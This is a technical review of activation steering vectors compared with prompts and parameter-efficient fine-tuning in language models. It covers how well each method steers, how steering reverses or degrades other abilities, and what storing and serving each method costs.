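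In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the precision of a goal affects steering, using three levels of precision. A broad goal might be to sound enthusiastic, a more specific one to use celebratory emphasis, and an exact one to include the word "hooray". They tested goals for personality, sentiment and language features in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below are averages across all of these features and models, calculated from their results. Each score is a harmonic mean like AxBench's, but on a scale from 0 to 4.

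| Method | Broad goal | Specific manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Extracted vector | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |
| Written instruction | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |

The trained vector did as well as a plain instruction on broad goals. When the goal was exact wording, it scored less than half as much as the instruction, but far more than the extracted vector. One likely reason is that "hooray" needs to appear only once, and a vector that makes the word more likely at every token can easily be too weak to produce it or strong enough to repeat it.

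Extracted vectors show a similar pattern for writing styles. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested vectors for 36 styles on two models. Bullet points, a formal tone and capital letters for emphasis, which can affect a whole text, were among the easiest to produce in both models. Rhyme, which matters mainly at the ends of lines, was among the hardest, along with screenplay format and conditional phrasing.

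A prompt can also state a new condition, such as "answer in French if the question mentions a price, and otherwise in English", and can combine several in a few sentences. A constant vector can turn on a conditional rule that the weights already contain, as in the two-token example with ReLU neurons, but it can't directly add a new one.

### Prompts and vectors in summarisation

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) compared prompts and vectors on a practical task. The researchers had 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used extracted vectors to try to control the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity.

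For the smallest Llama model, this is how prompts and vectors changed the average sentiment of news summaries, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Method | Strongly negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Strongly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | – | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | – |
| Vector (strengths −2, −1, 1 and 2) | −0.55 | −0.30 | – | 0.20 | 0.79 |

At a strength of 1, the vector was about as effective as the prompt, and at 2 it was much more effective. Prompts hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but strong vectors lowered it. As strength increased, the model first invented facts that suited the desired tone, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and then repeated words associated with the vector. It invented facts more often when steered for sentiment than for readability.

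Combining a prompt with a vector gave the best balance. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a matching prompt and a vector of strength 0.5 shifted sentiment by about as much as a vector of strength 1.5 alone. The benefit depends on keeping the vector's strength moderate. When Braun and colleagues steered the topic of summaries in a small Qwen model at strengths above 1, the combination reduced quality more than the vector alone.

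The vector's main practical advantage over a written prompt is that a developer can adjust sentiment in small steps by changing one number, the steering strength, while words such as "slightly" and "very" give only rough control. But the developer has to choose the strength carefully. In AxBench, stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the request. Bao and colleagues train the strength together with the vector's direction because, they say, choosing it separately can require hundreds of sample answers for a single vector.

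A vector also takes up no space in the context, whereas a long instruction uses tokens in every conversation. If the vector is added only at the prompt, its influence could fade as the text gets longer. Bao and colleagues found that their prompt-only vectors could remain effective in Qwen2.5-32B with contexts of about 1,000 tokens, which is short for many applications.

### Larger models

Prompting benefits more from larger models than learned vectors do. Braun and colleagues found that both methods improved with model size, but vectors gave stronger control in small models and about equal control in large ones. In AxBench, the prompt's average score rose from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52.

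On Gemma-3-27B, the largest model in the RePS tests, the prompt still did clearly better. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which came closest to prompting or surpassed it, has results only for models with up to 9 billion parameters. None of the comparisons includes a model released in 2026, and such models may follow complex instructions better than the ones tested.

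## When do learned vectors fail or damage other abilities?

Most steering scores are averages over many prompts, so a vector with a good score can still push individual answers the wrong way. It can also weaken abilities that the score does not measure.

### The same vector on different inputs

Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the effect of an extracted vector varies widely between inputs. For some behaviours, a reasonable change to the prompt made the vector fail.

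Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause, using Llama-2-7B-chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions. Each set tests one behaviour, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week. For each behaviour, Braun extracted a vector at layer 13 from 250 questions, using both answers to each one, then added it while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured

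$$\Delta m(x) = \big[\text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)\big]_{\text{steered}} - \big[\text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)\big]_{\text{unsteered}}$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y^-$ is the other one. A negative value means that steering made the behaviour less likely, although the model may still choose the same answer as before.

In tests by Tan and colleagues, steering vectors pushed the answer the wrong way on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. They trace part of this variation to biases unrelated to the behaviour, such as a preference for answering "A" rather than "B".

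### What predicts a reversal

Braun found two warning signs in the training data, both of which a developer can check before steering anything.

Steering tends to be harder when the pairs of answers used to build the vector disagree about direction. The vector is the average of the differences between hidden states in each pair. If these differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, and the average is shorter than a typical difference. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences had the same length, their average cosine with the vector would be about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and below 0.25 for the hardest.

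The second sign is overlap. Braun projected the hidden states onto the line through the two groups' averages and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

which is the distance between the averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If the averages are 2 apart, a spread of 0.5 gives a *d′* of 4 and almost no overlap, while a spread of 2 gives a *d′* of 1 and a lot of overlap.

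Across the 36 behaviours, low agreement and low *d′* were both associated with smaller effects and more reversals. The lengths of the differences varied by about the same proportion for easy and hard behaviours, so Braun concludes that the main problem is direction rather than strength.

For the hard behaviours, a trained classifier could still find a direction that separated the two groups almost completely. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour along a single direction that averaging misses, because the test used only 1,000 hidden states with 4,096 coordinates each. A plane can almost always separate so few points in so many dimensions, whatever their labels.

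Braun also extracted vectors in seven ways, adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet all seven kinds reversed between 29% and 43% of answers. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind were usually hard to steer with the others. Braun therefore attributes the unreliability to how the model represents the behaviour. However, the vectors' effects on individual questions were often weakly correlated, and for some pairs of vectors the correlation was negative. Which answers are reversed therefore depends partly on the vector, so a better vector might reverse fewer.

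### Do the findings carry over to trained vectors?

All of these measurements used extracted vectors. Braun expects vectors trained with BiPO to behave similarly because they also add a constant, but did not test this. A shorter version of the study, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), also leaves the question to later work. Trained vectors might behave somewhat differently because training chooses them for their effect on the output, so they need not match the average difference between hidden states.

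How well trained vectors work also varies between behaviours. On AxBench, the scores of the trained vectors that Bao and colleagues tested had a standard deviation across concepts of about 0.32 to 0.40, compared with 0.23 to 0.24 for written prompts. The ten concepts on which one of their methods did worst in Gemma-2-2B all came from code or mathematics, such as "end-of-comment markers in code", and six of them never appeared in the answers.

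The best strength also depends on the request. Bao and colleagues retested a RePS vector by choosing its strength on a random half of the requests and scoring it on the other half. The score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906 depending on the split. These tests do not measure how often a trained vector makes a behaviour less likely.

### Too weak or too strong

A vector competes with the hidden state that it joins. Suppose the two are perpendicular. The next block normalises their sum, so the original state's share of the result depends only on the relative lengths:

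| Length of the vector relative to the hidden state | Original state's share after normalisation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 10 | 10% |

In the first row, the block receives almost the same input as before, but in the last row it receives nearly the same input for every token, whatever the text. The later layers were not trained on such inputs, so the output is likely to be repetitive or meaningless.

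*Why Steering Works* measures both sides of this trade-off using two matched answers to each question, one with the target concept and one with its opposite. "Preference" is the log-odds of the first answer against the second, and "utility" is based on their total probability. As steering strength increased, preference rose linearly and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. LoRA and direct weight changes gave curves of the same shape, so the trade-off is not specific to vectors.

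The paper explains the loss by assuming that normal hidden states lie near a low-dimensional surface, and that later layers become less reliable as steering moves a state away from it. Curves derived from this assumption fit the measurements well, but other explanations could produce similar curves. The utility measure is also narrow because it falls even when the model prefers a third, equally good answer.

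The range of usable steering strengths can be small. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), extracted vectors in the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B left all 313 answers coherent at strength 1, but only 20% at strength 3 and 1.3% at strength 5. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that beyond a certain strength, the steering effect stops growing while perplexity and repetition rise sharply.

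Standard tests can miss the damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that losses on knowledge and fluency tests did not predict when a model's answers would stop making sense. Amplifying a trait made answers incoherent at lower steering strengths than suppressing one did. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted answers.

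Bao and colleagues measured the trade-off for trained vectors by scaling the vectors down after training. The table covers vectors trained with the likelihood loss and added at every token. The steering score comes from requests that tell the model to avoid the concept, which makes steering harder. Accuracy comes from shortened versions of GSM8K and MMLU, which the model answered while a vector steered it towards an unrelated concept.

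| Strength | Gemma-2-9B: steering | GSM8K | MMLU | Qwen2.5-32B: steering | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | 93.0% | 74.0% | – | 97.0% | 74.0% |
| 50% | 0.12 | 75.2% | 71.4% | 0.15 | 82.0% | 62.7% |
| 80% | 0.33 | 32.4% | 67.2% | 0.67 | 32.7% | 51.5% |
| 100% | 0.79 | 8.6% | 54.2% | 0.91 | 6.6% | 41.1% |

Halving the steering strength restored most of the arithmetic accuracy but removed most of the steering effect. Some of the accuracy was lost because the format of the answers changed. When the concept was a feature of code, the model sometimes wrote a correct program without working out the answer, and the researchers marked this as wrong.

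### Training the strength and the direction together

Bao and colleagues respond by training the strength *α* along with the direction *v* and adding the vector at only a few prompt tokens.

Their rules for joint training come from asking what should happen as the model's width *n*, the length of its hidden states, grows. The entries of the hidden state stay about the same size, so the entries of *αv* should too. One training step changes the product by

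$$(\Delta\alpha)\,v + \alpha\,(\Delta v) + (\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v)$$

Each of these three terms should also stay about the same size as the width *n* grows. Otherwise one of the two parts would barely learn, or the vector would grow out of control. The Adam optimiser, which Bao and colleagues use, rescales gradients so that each trained number moves by roughly its learning rate *η*. The last term is therefore about $\eta_\alpha \eta_v$, so if one learning rate grows with the width, the other must shrink in proportion. The first two terms also limit the starting values, which must not grow faster with *n* than the corresponding learning rates.

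Many choices satisfy these conditions. Bao and colleagues follow a common convention for starting values and set

$$v_0,\ \eta_v \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \alpha_0,\ \eta_\alpha \propto \sqrt{n}$$

For a width of 4,096, the entries of *v* start at around 1/64 and *α* starts at around 64, each multiplied by a constant. Quadrupling the width halves the starting entries of *v* and doubles the starting *α*.

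The theory does not supply the constants, so Bao and colleagues find them by a grid search, once for each layer of a model, and reuse them for every concept. The best results needed fairly large starting values and learning rates for *α*, and poor choices led to much weaker steering. The searches covered three models that differ in more than width, so they don't test the predicted scaling. The main comparison also leaves out a vector trained directly, without the split into *α* and *v*, at an equally well-tuned learning rate. It is therefore unclear how much the split contributes.

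### Steering only a few prompt tokens

The prompt-only version adds the vector at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. Adding it to the whole prompt brought out the concept more strongly but gave worse answers overall. These are the AxBench scores, with the preference loss taken from RePS:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
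| Likelihood loss: every token, strength chosen afterwards | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Likelihood loss: every token, strength trained | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Likelihood loss: prompt only, strength trained | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Preference loss: every token, strength chosen afterwards | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Preference loss: every token, strength trained | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Preference loss: prompt only, strength trained | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

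Training the strength helped most with the likelihood loss and made little difference with the preference loss on the Gemma models. The prompt-only vector scored highest of any vector on all three models. On Qwen it scored 0.042 above the written prompt, but the test covered only 100 concepts and the lead is about as large as its standard error, so the two are best treated as equal there. On Gemma-2-9B the written prompt scored clearly higher.

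The effect on other abilities was larger. The next table gives results for the likelihood loss. It shows accuracy on the short GSM8K test, followed by a rating from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appears in the same answers. The prompts contain five worked examples and are about 1,000 tokens long.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
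| Written prompt | 61.0%, 1.12 | 88.6%, 1.33 | 93.4%, 1.55 |
| Vector at every token | 10.7%, 1.18 | 8.6%, 0.96 | 6.6%, 1.02 |
| Prompt-only vector | 50.5%, 0.33 | 68.4%, 0.51 | 78.2%, 1.02 |

On the Gemma models, the prompt-only vector preserved more arithmetic partly because it steered less in these long prompts. The Qwen result is stronger evidence because the model expressed the concept equally with both vectors, but accuracy was 78.2% with the prompt-only vector and 6.6% with the other. The advantage did not extend to MMLU, where accuracy on Gemma-2-9B was about the same with the two vectors (55.4% and 54.2%).

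The prompt-only vector also kept steering Qwen toward the concept when the model was asked to avoid it, scoring 0.71 on that test versus 0.13 for the written prompt. The every-token vector at 80% strength had a similar steering score, 0.67, but less than half the GSM8K accuracy.

To see why the two kinds of vector differ, Bao and colleagues examined attention in Gemma-2-2B for one concept and one request. Several heads almost stopped attending to the words of the request with the every-token vector, while attention stayed close to normal with the prompt-only vector. One example is not enough to establish the cause. The best directions for the two kinds also had cosine similarities below 0.25, so a developer cannot convert one kind into the other by changing which tokens it is added to.

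### Writing preferences

Subbiah and colleagues tested vectors for 36 writing styles outside the setting that produced them. They used extracted vectors, so their results may overstate the problems of trained ones. For each style, they searched for the layer and strength that expressed it best while keeping average coherence at or above 75 out of 100.

Even with this tuning, some vectors failed. The failures were more often a missing style in Llama-3.1-8B and incoherent text in Qwen2.5-7B. Emojis worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama, and words that imitate sounds worked in Llama but not in Qwen, so a style's difficulty depends partly on the model.

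The researchers extracted and tuned the vectors on general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. When they used the vectors for emails and summaries, many styles became weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and section headers transferred poorly in both models, but the tweet style became stronger. Part of the change may come from the scoring, because the two settings used different judge models and scales.

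### Adding several vectors

Subbiah and colleagues also steered for two styles at once and compared several ways to combine the vectors. The table shows the average expression of the two styles, the change from using each vector alone, and coherence, all on 100-point scales.

| Method | Qwen: expression | Change | Coherence | Llama: expression | Change | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
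| Add at different layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the styles, and one style often dominated with the more coherent methods. For emails and summaries with four styles, most methods scored zero or less on a scale from −2 to 2.

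Geometry accounts for part of the decline. If *k* vectors are perpendicular and have the same length, adding them at full strength makes the total $\sqrt{k}$ times as long as one vector, so four vectors push the hidden state twice as far as one. Averaging them keeps the total short but gives each style only 1/*k* of its original push, or a quarter for four styles. In the equal-length methods, the researchers kept the overall strength fixed as they added vectors, and coherence rose while the styles faded. They suggest raising the strength for each additional vector, which requires more tuning and is more likely to push the hidden state outside its normal range.

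When Cao and colleagues combined trained vectors for related behaviours, the vectors strengthened rather than weakened each other, probably because they were far from perpendicular.

### Limits of form and failures of fitting

Some failures come from the form of the method and would occur whatever values the vector or offset had. For example, a fixed logit offset favours the same tokens in every context, and a constant vector cannot encode details that change between requests.

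Reversals are harder to classify. For a short vector *v*, the shift in the logit gap on a prompt *x* is approximately

$$\Delta m(x) \approx g(x) \cdot v$$

where *g(x)* is the gradient of the gap with respect to the hidden state. If two prompts have opposite gradients, any short vector that helps one hurts the other, and this is a limit of form. But 500 gradients with 4,096 coordinates each are usually linearly independent, and in that case some vector raises the gap on all 500 prompts. Braun concludes that a constant vector is too simple for many behaviours. The reversals alone do not prove this, because they show only that the average difference was the wrong vector. A vector fitted to those 500 prompts might still fail on the next one, for lack of data.

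Other failures clearly come from how the vector is trained. The plain trained vector that scored almost zero in the original AxBench study did far better after improved training, although its form stayed the same.

The damage to arithmetic probably also comes, at least in part, from how the vectors were trained. The reward-trained vectors described earlier, one per layer, improved accuracy on GSM8K, so constant vectors do not always damage arithmetic. The AxBench vectors were trained on answers to everyday requests, and nothing in that training penalised a loss of mathematical ability.

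The training loss helps distinguish the two kinds of failure. If the loss stays high across different learning rates and starting values, the form of the vector is a plausible cause. If the loss is low but the vector fails on new prompts, more varied training examples are the first thing to try.

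## What do these methods cost to store and serve?

Llama-3.1-8B, which many of the experiments above used, makes a convenient example. It has 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Each layer caches keys and values for 8 attention heads with 128 numbers each, so one token of context takes up 2 × 8 × 128 × 32 = 65,536 numbers. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, the files have these sizes:

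| What is stored | Calculation | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed logit offset | One per vocabulary token | 128,256 | 257 kB |
| One vector per layer | 32 × 4,096 | 131,072 | 262 kB |
| Soft prompt, 64 positions | 64 × 4,096 | 262,144 | 524 kB |
| Learned prefix, 64 positions | 64 × 65,536 | 4.2 million | 8.4 MB |
| LM-Steer matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 33.6 MB |
| LoRA, rank 8, all linear layers | 8 × 32 × 81,920 | 21.0 million | 41.9 MB |
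| The whole model | – | 8.0 billion | 16 GB |

In the LoRA row, 81,920 is the number of inputs plus outputs, added up over the seven weight matrices of a layer.

Storing separate settings for a million users would take 262 GB with one vector per layer, 42 TB with LoRA, and 16,000 TB with separate fine-tuned models. But file size can understate the memory needed during serving. Once the network has computed a soft prompt's keys and values, they take up 8.4 MB of cache, as much as those of a learned prefix or a written prompt of the same length.

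### The cost of training

Training fewer numbers saves less computation than the table suggests. For each token and each *N* × *N* weight matrix, full fine-tuning needs *N*² multiplications to compute the output, *N*² to pass the gradient back to the input, and *N*² to find the gradient of the weights. A frozen matrix skips only the last of these. LoRA at rank *R* adds 6*NR*, so its share of the full cost is

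$$\frac{2N^2 + 6NR}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2R}{N}$$

or 67% for a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8. This calculation comes from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), and it leaves out attention. A soft prompt trains far fewer numbers but also costs about two thirds, because its gradients have to pass through every layer.

Training only requires computing gradients back to the lowest trained part, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* points out. In a 32-layer model, a vector added after layer 20 needs gradients through only the last 12 layers, so training it takes about 46% of the compute of full fine-tuning. LM-Steer acts after the last layer, so training it takes little more compute than the forward pass. The fixed offset of Cohen and colleagues needs sampled answers instead of gradients.

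*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites a rule of thumb that full fine-tuning needs 16 GB of memory per billion parameters, or about 128 GB for an 8B model. Much of that memory holds gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which frozen weights do not need. For GPT-3, LoRA reduced the requirement from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, the size of the 175 billion frozen weights at 16 bits.

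Training also stores activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. The memory they take up grows with batch size, text length and model depth. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) states that adapters leave this memory unchanged, but the details depend on the method, because computing the gradient of a trained matrix or scaling factor requires its input, while computing the gradient of an added vector does not.

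This may help explain why training fewer parameters did not always save memory in *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (Tenison, Ahn and colleagues, 2026). On Llama-3.2-1B, IA3, which trains only scaling factors, used 19.8 GB to train 0.01% of the parameters, while LoRA used 19.1 GB to train 0.45%. Soft prompts used 14.3 GB and prefixes 13.5 GB, although soft prompts had only a tenth as many trained parameters as prefixes.

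### Serving one adapted model or many

A developer who needs only one adapted model can add the LoRA update to the weights once, and the model then runs as fast as before. The developer can also store a constant vector as a bias, or multiply an LM-Steer matrix into the output embeddings. A prefix generally cannot be merged into the weights, so it requires extra computation for every new token.

Han and colleagues compared each method's decoding time with that of the unsteered model. LoRA took the same time (a ratio of 1.00), LM-Steer took 1.24 times as long, and DExperts took 1.98 times as long. LM-Steer has less than a tenth as many trained parameters as LoRA. Its extra multiplication is only about 0.2% of GPT-2 Large's arithmetic, so most of the 24% delay probably comes from how the software runs it.

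Merging is impractical when many users each have their own LoRA. *CaraServe* (2024) explains that one copy of the model can hold only one merged update at a time, so *n* users would need *n* copies. For 100 users of Llama-3.1-8B, those copies would take 1.6 TB of GPU memory. Servers instead keep one frozen model, compute each user's low-rank update separately, and add it to the shared result.

*S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that served 2,000 adapters in this way. Its throughput fell slightly as the number of adapters grew, then levelled off at about 100 adapters in most tests. A GPU processes a limited number of requests at once, so beyond that point extra adapters just stay in storage. The serving overhead therefore depends on how many different adapters are active at once.

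### Prefill and decoding

A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. The GPU reads each weight matrix from memory once and uses it for the whole prompt, so arithmetic usually limits the speed. In decoding, the model generates one token per step for each request, but the GPU still reads all the weights at every step, so reading from memory limits the speed. Servers decode many requests together so that the requests share each read of the weights.

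Requests with different adapters share only the frozen weights. If 32 requests each use their own rank-8 LoRA, the GPU must read 1.3 GB of adapters at every step in addition to the 16 GB of weights, about 8% more than the weights alone.

Measured slowdowns can be much larger. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran batches of 256 requests with vLLM, a widely used serving program. Increasing the number of different adapters from 8 to 128 raised the time per step from 22 to 49 milliseconds for Llama-3.2-3B and from 36 to 80 milliseconds for Mistral-7B.

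Much of this delay is avoidable. For each adapter, vLLM reserves enough GPU work for the entire batch. If a block of work covers 16 requests, an adapter with ten requests needs one block but gets 16, so the GPU schedules and discards 15 unnecessary blocks. Without changing the adapters, Li and colleagues matched the reserved work to each batch and tuned the block sizes. With 128 adapters, this raised throughput to 2.3 times the original for Llama and 2.4 times for Mistral.

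### Adapters for the prompt only

*PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026), short for prefill-only fine-tuning, applies adapters only to the prompt, using either LoRA or DiReFT, the simpler version of ReFT. The adapter changes the prompt's cached keys and values, and the frozen model then writes the answer without it, so the adapter adds no computation during decoding. The prompt-only steering vectors of Bao and colleagues have the same advantage.

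With 512 adapters on Llama 3.1 70B, prompt-only DiReFT at rank 8 reached 1.9 times the throughput of ordinary LoRA at rank 1, and prompt-only LoRA reached 1.87 times. The test favored prompt-only methods because nearly all the work was decoding. Half the prompts had fewer than about 17 tokens, while the answers averaged about 1,000. The speedup would be smaller for long documents with short answers.

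The ordinary LoRA runs used vLLM's existing software, which also affects the comparison. On the 8B model, LoRA had about half the throughput of prompt-only DiReFT. Reading the adapters from memory is unlikely to explain this gap, because 32 rank-1 adapters take up only about 1% as much memory as the weights. Part of PreFT's lead probably comes from avoiding the kind of overhead that LoRazor reduces, but Li and colleagues did not time PreFT against their improved version.

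In supervised training, prompt-only adapters had a higher loss than ordinary ones of the same size. Raising the rank reduced the loss with almost no effect on speed. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy on later tests (*p* = 0.083), but this result combines two models. For the 8B model, the prompt-only version scored lower in seven of eight comparisons and averaged 1.5 points lower across all eight. The 1B model showed no consistent difference.

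They also trained adapters with rewards for correct answers. Each cell in the table shows the average difference between prompt-only and ordinary adapters over six comparisons, in percentage points. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| MATH | −2.4 | −3.1 |
| HumanEval | +1.1 | −1.2 |

Lanpouthakoun and colleagues describe the methods as close to parity on MATH and HumanEval, with a gap on GSM8K, but by these averages MATH looks more like GSM8K than HumanEval. The individual results are noisy, with differences from −10 to +13 points, and ten of the twelve Llama runs on MATH scored below the untrained model. In one GSM8K comparison, prompt-only LoRA led ordinary LoRA by 9 points, but it trailed by 11 when ordinary LoRA used its best learning rate.

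Li and colleagues tested PreFT independently, with supervised training on four tasks. They also took an ordinary LoRA and switched it off after the prompt. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Model and task | Untrained | PreFT | LoRA, off after the prompt | LoRA throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, science questions | 38.0 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, database queries | 44.0 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 65.3 |
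| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 45.5 | 50.4 | 46.0 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 6.1 | 35.9 | 37.6 | 44.0 |
| Mistral-7B, science questions | 74.0 | 87.4 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| Mistral-7B, database queries | 57.1 | 64.6 | 65.2 | 68.4 |
| Mistral-7B, medical questions | 47.5 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 10.5 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 54.3 |

PreFT kept most of the benefit of training but averaged 4.7 points below LoRA applied throughout. On Mistral, training the adapter specifically for prompt-only use made little difference.

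LoRazor keeps each adapter on for only part of the answer. A small classifier checks the hidden state after every step and switches the adapter off for the rest of the answer once the risk of a wrong answer seems low. Together with the better scheduling, this gave 2.6 to 3 times vLLM's throughput but lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points.

Lanpouthakoun and colleagues tested whether the influence of a prompt-only adapter fades during a long answer by requesting texts of up to 20,000 words. Prompt-only LoRA kept to the requested length as well as ordinary LoRA did. Prompt-only DiReFT wrote far too much, and for most requests of 2,000 words or more it kept writing until it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. Raising its rank from 16 to 128 did not help, and the cause is unknown.

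### Sharing cached prompts

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions or a long document. A server can process that text once and reuse its keys and values. PreFT prevents users with different adapters from sharing these keys and values, because each adapter changes the prompt's hidden states.

*Activated LoRA* (2025) instead keeps the adapter off for the prompt and switches it on just before the answer, so the prompt's cache is identical for the frozen model and all adapters. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) adds this to vLLM, where requests to an adapter and to the frozen model can reuse each other's cached prompts. *PrefillShare* (2026) also processes the prompt with the frozen model, but it can generate the answer with a fully fine-tuned model. These methods save work in prefill but still have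 the overhead of the adapted weights during decoding, so they suit long shared documents with short answers.

A logit offset or LM-Steer matrix acts after the last layer, so it doesn't change the keys and values cached for a given text. Users with different offsets can therefore share the entire cache for a prompt. A vector added after layer 20 changes the cache only in later layers.

### How should efficiency claims be measured?

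In *On representation steering* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, the first author of AxBench, argues that researchers should calculate a steering method's memory and computation separately and compare both with those of a written prompt, at the context lengths people actually use. Wu objects to the way steering papers often present a single added vector as needing almost no extra resources. A prompt of *x* tokens in a context of *C* tokens takes up *x*/*C* of the cache, and this share shrinks as contexts grow.

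Wu's own percentages are unreliable. For a 50-token prompt in a context of about 16,000 tokens, the text gives 0.0001% extra computation and the table gives 0.008%. The formulas also assume keys and values of 64 numbers per layer, much smaller than in a typical 7B model. The same comparison with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B and a context of 4,096 tokens gives:

| Addition | Memory | Relative to the cache | Extra arithmetic per generated token |
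|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt, 100 tokens | 13.1 MB | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| One vector per layer | 262 kB | 0.05% | 0.002% |
| LoRA, rank 8, unmerged | 41.9 MB | 7.8% | 0.2% |

The vectors take up one-fiftieth of the memory the prompt does, but replacing the prompt with them shrinks the cache by only about 2%. This supports Wu's main point that efficiency alone is a weak reason to replace a short instruction. Replacing thousands of tokens of worked examples would save much more, and so would using a prefix that shortens answers, as in ReasonCACHE.

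Operation counts can also badly underestimate the delay. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, timed added vectors in vLLM on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, setting every vector to zero so that the text would stay the same length. Adding a vector at each of the 28 layers increases the arithmetic by about 0.003%, but it reduced throughput by 6.5% for long outputs and 12.3% for short ones. For long outputs, adding a vector at just one layer caused about two thirds of that loss, so much of the slowdown comes from interrupting the model's normal computation at all. The choice of software mattered far more. With vectors at every layer, EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens per second, compared with 653 for pyreft, an older library.
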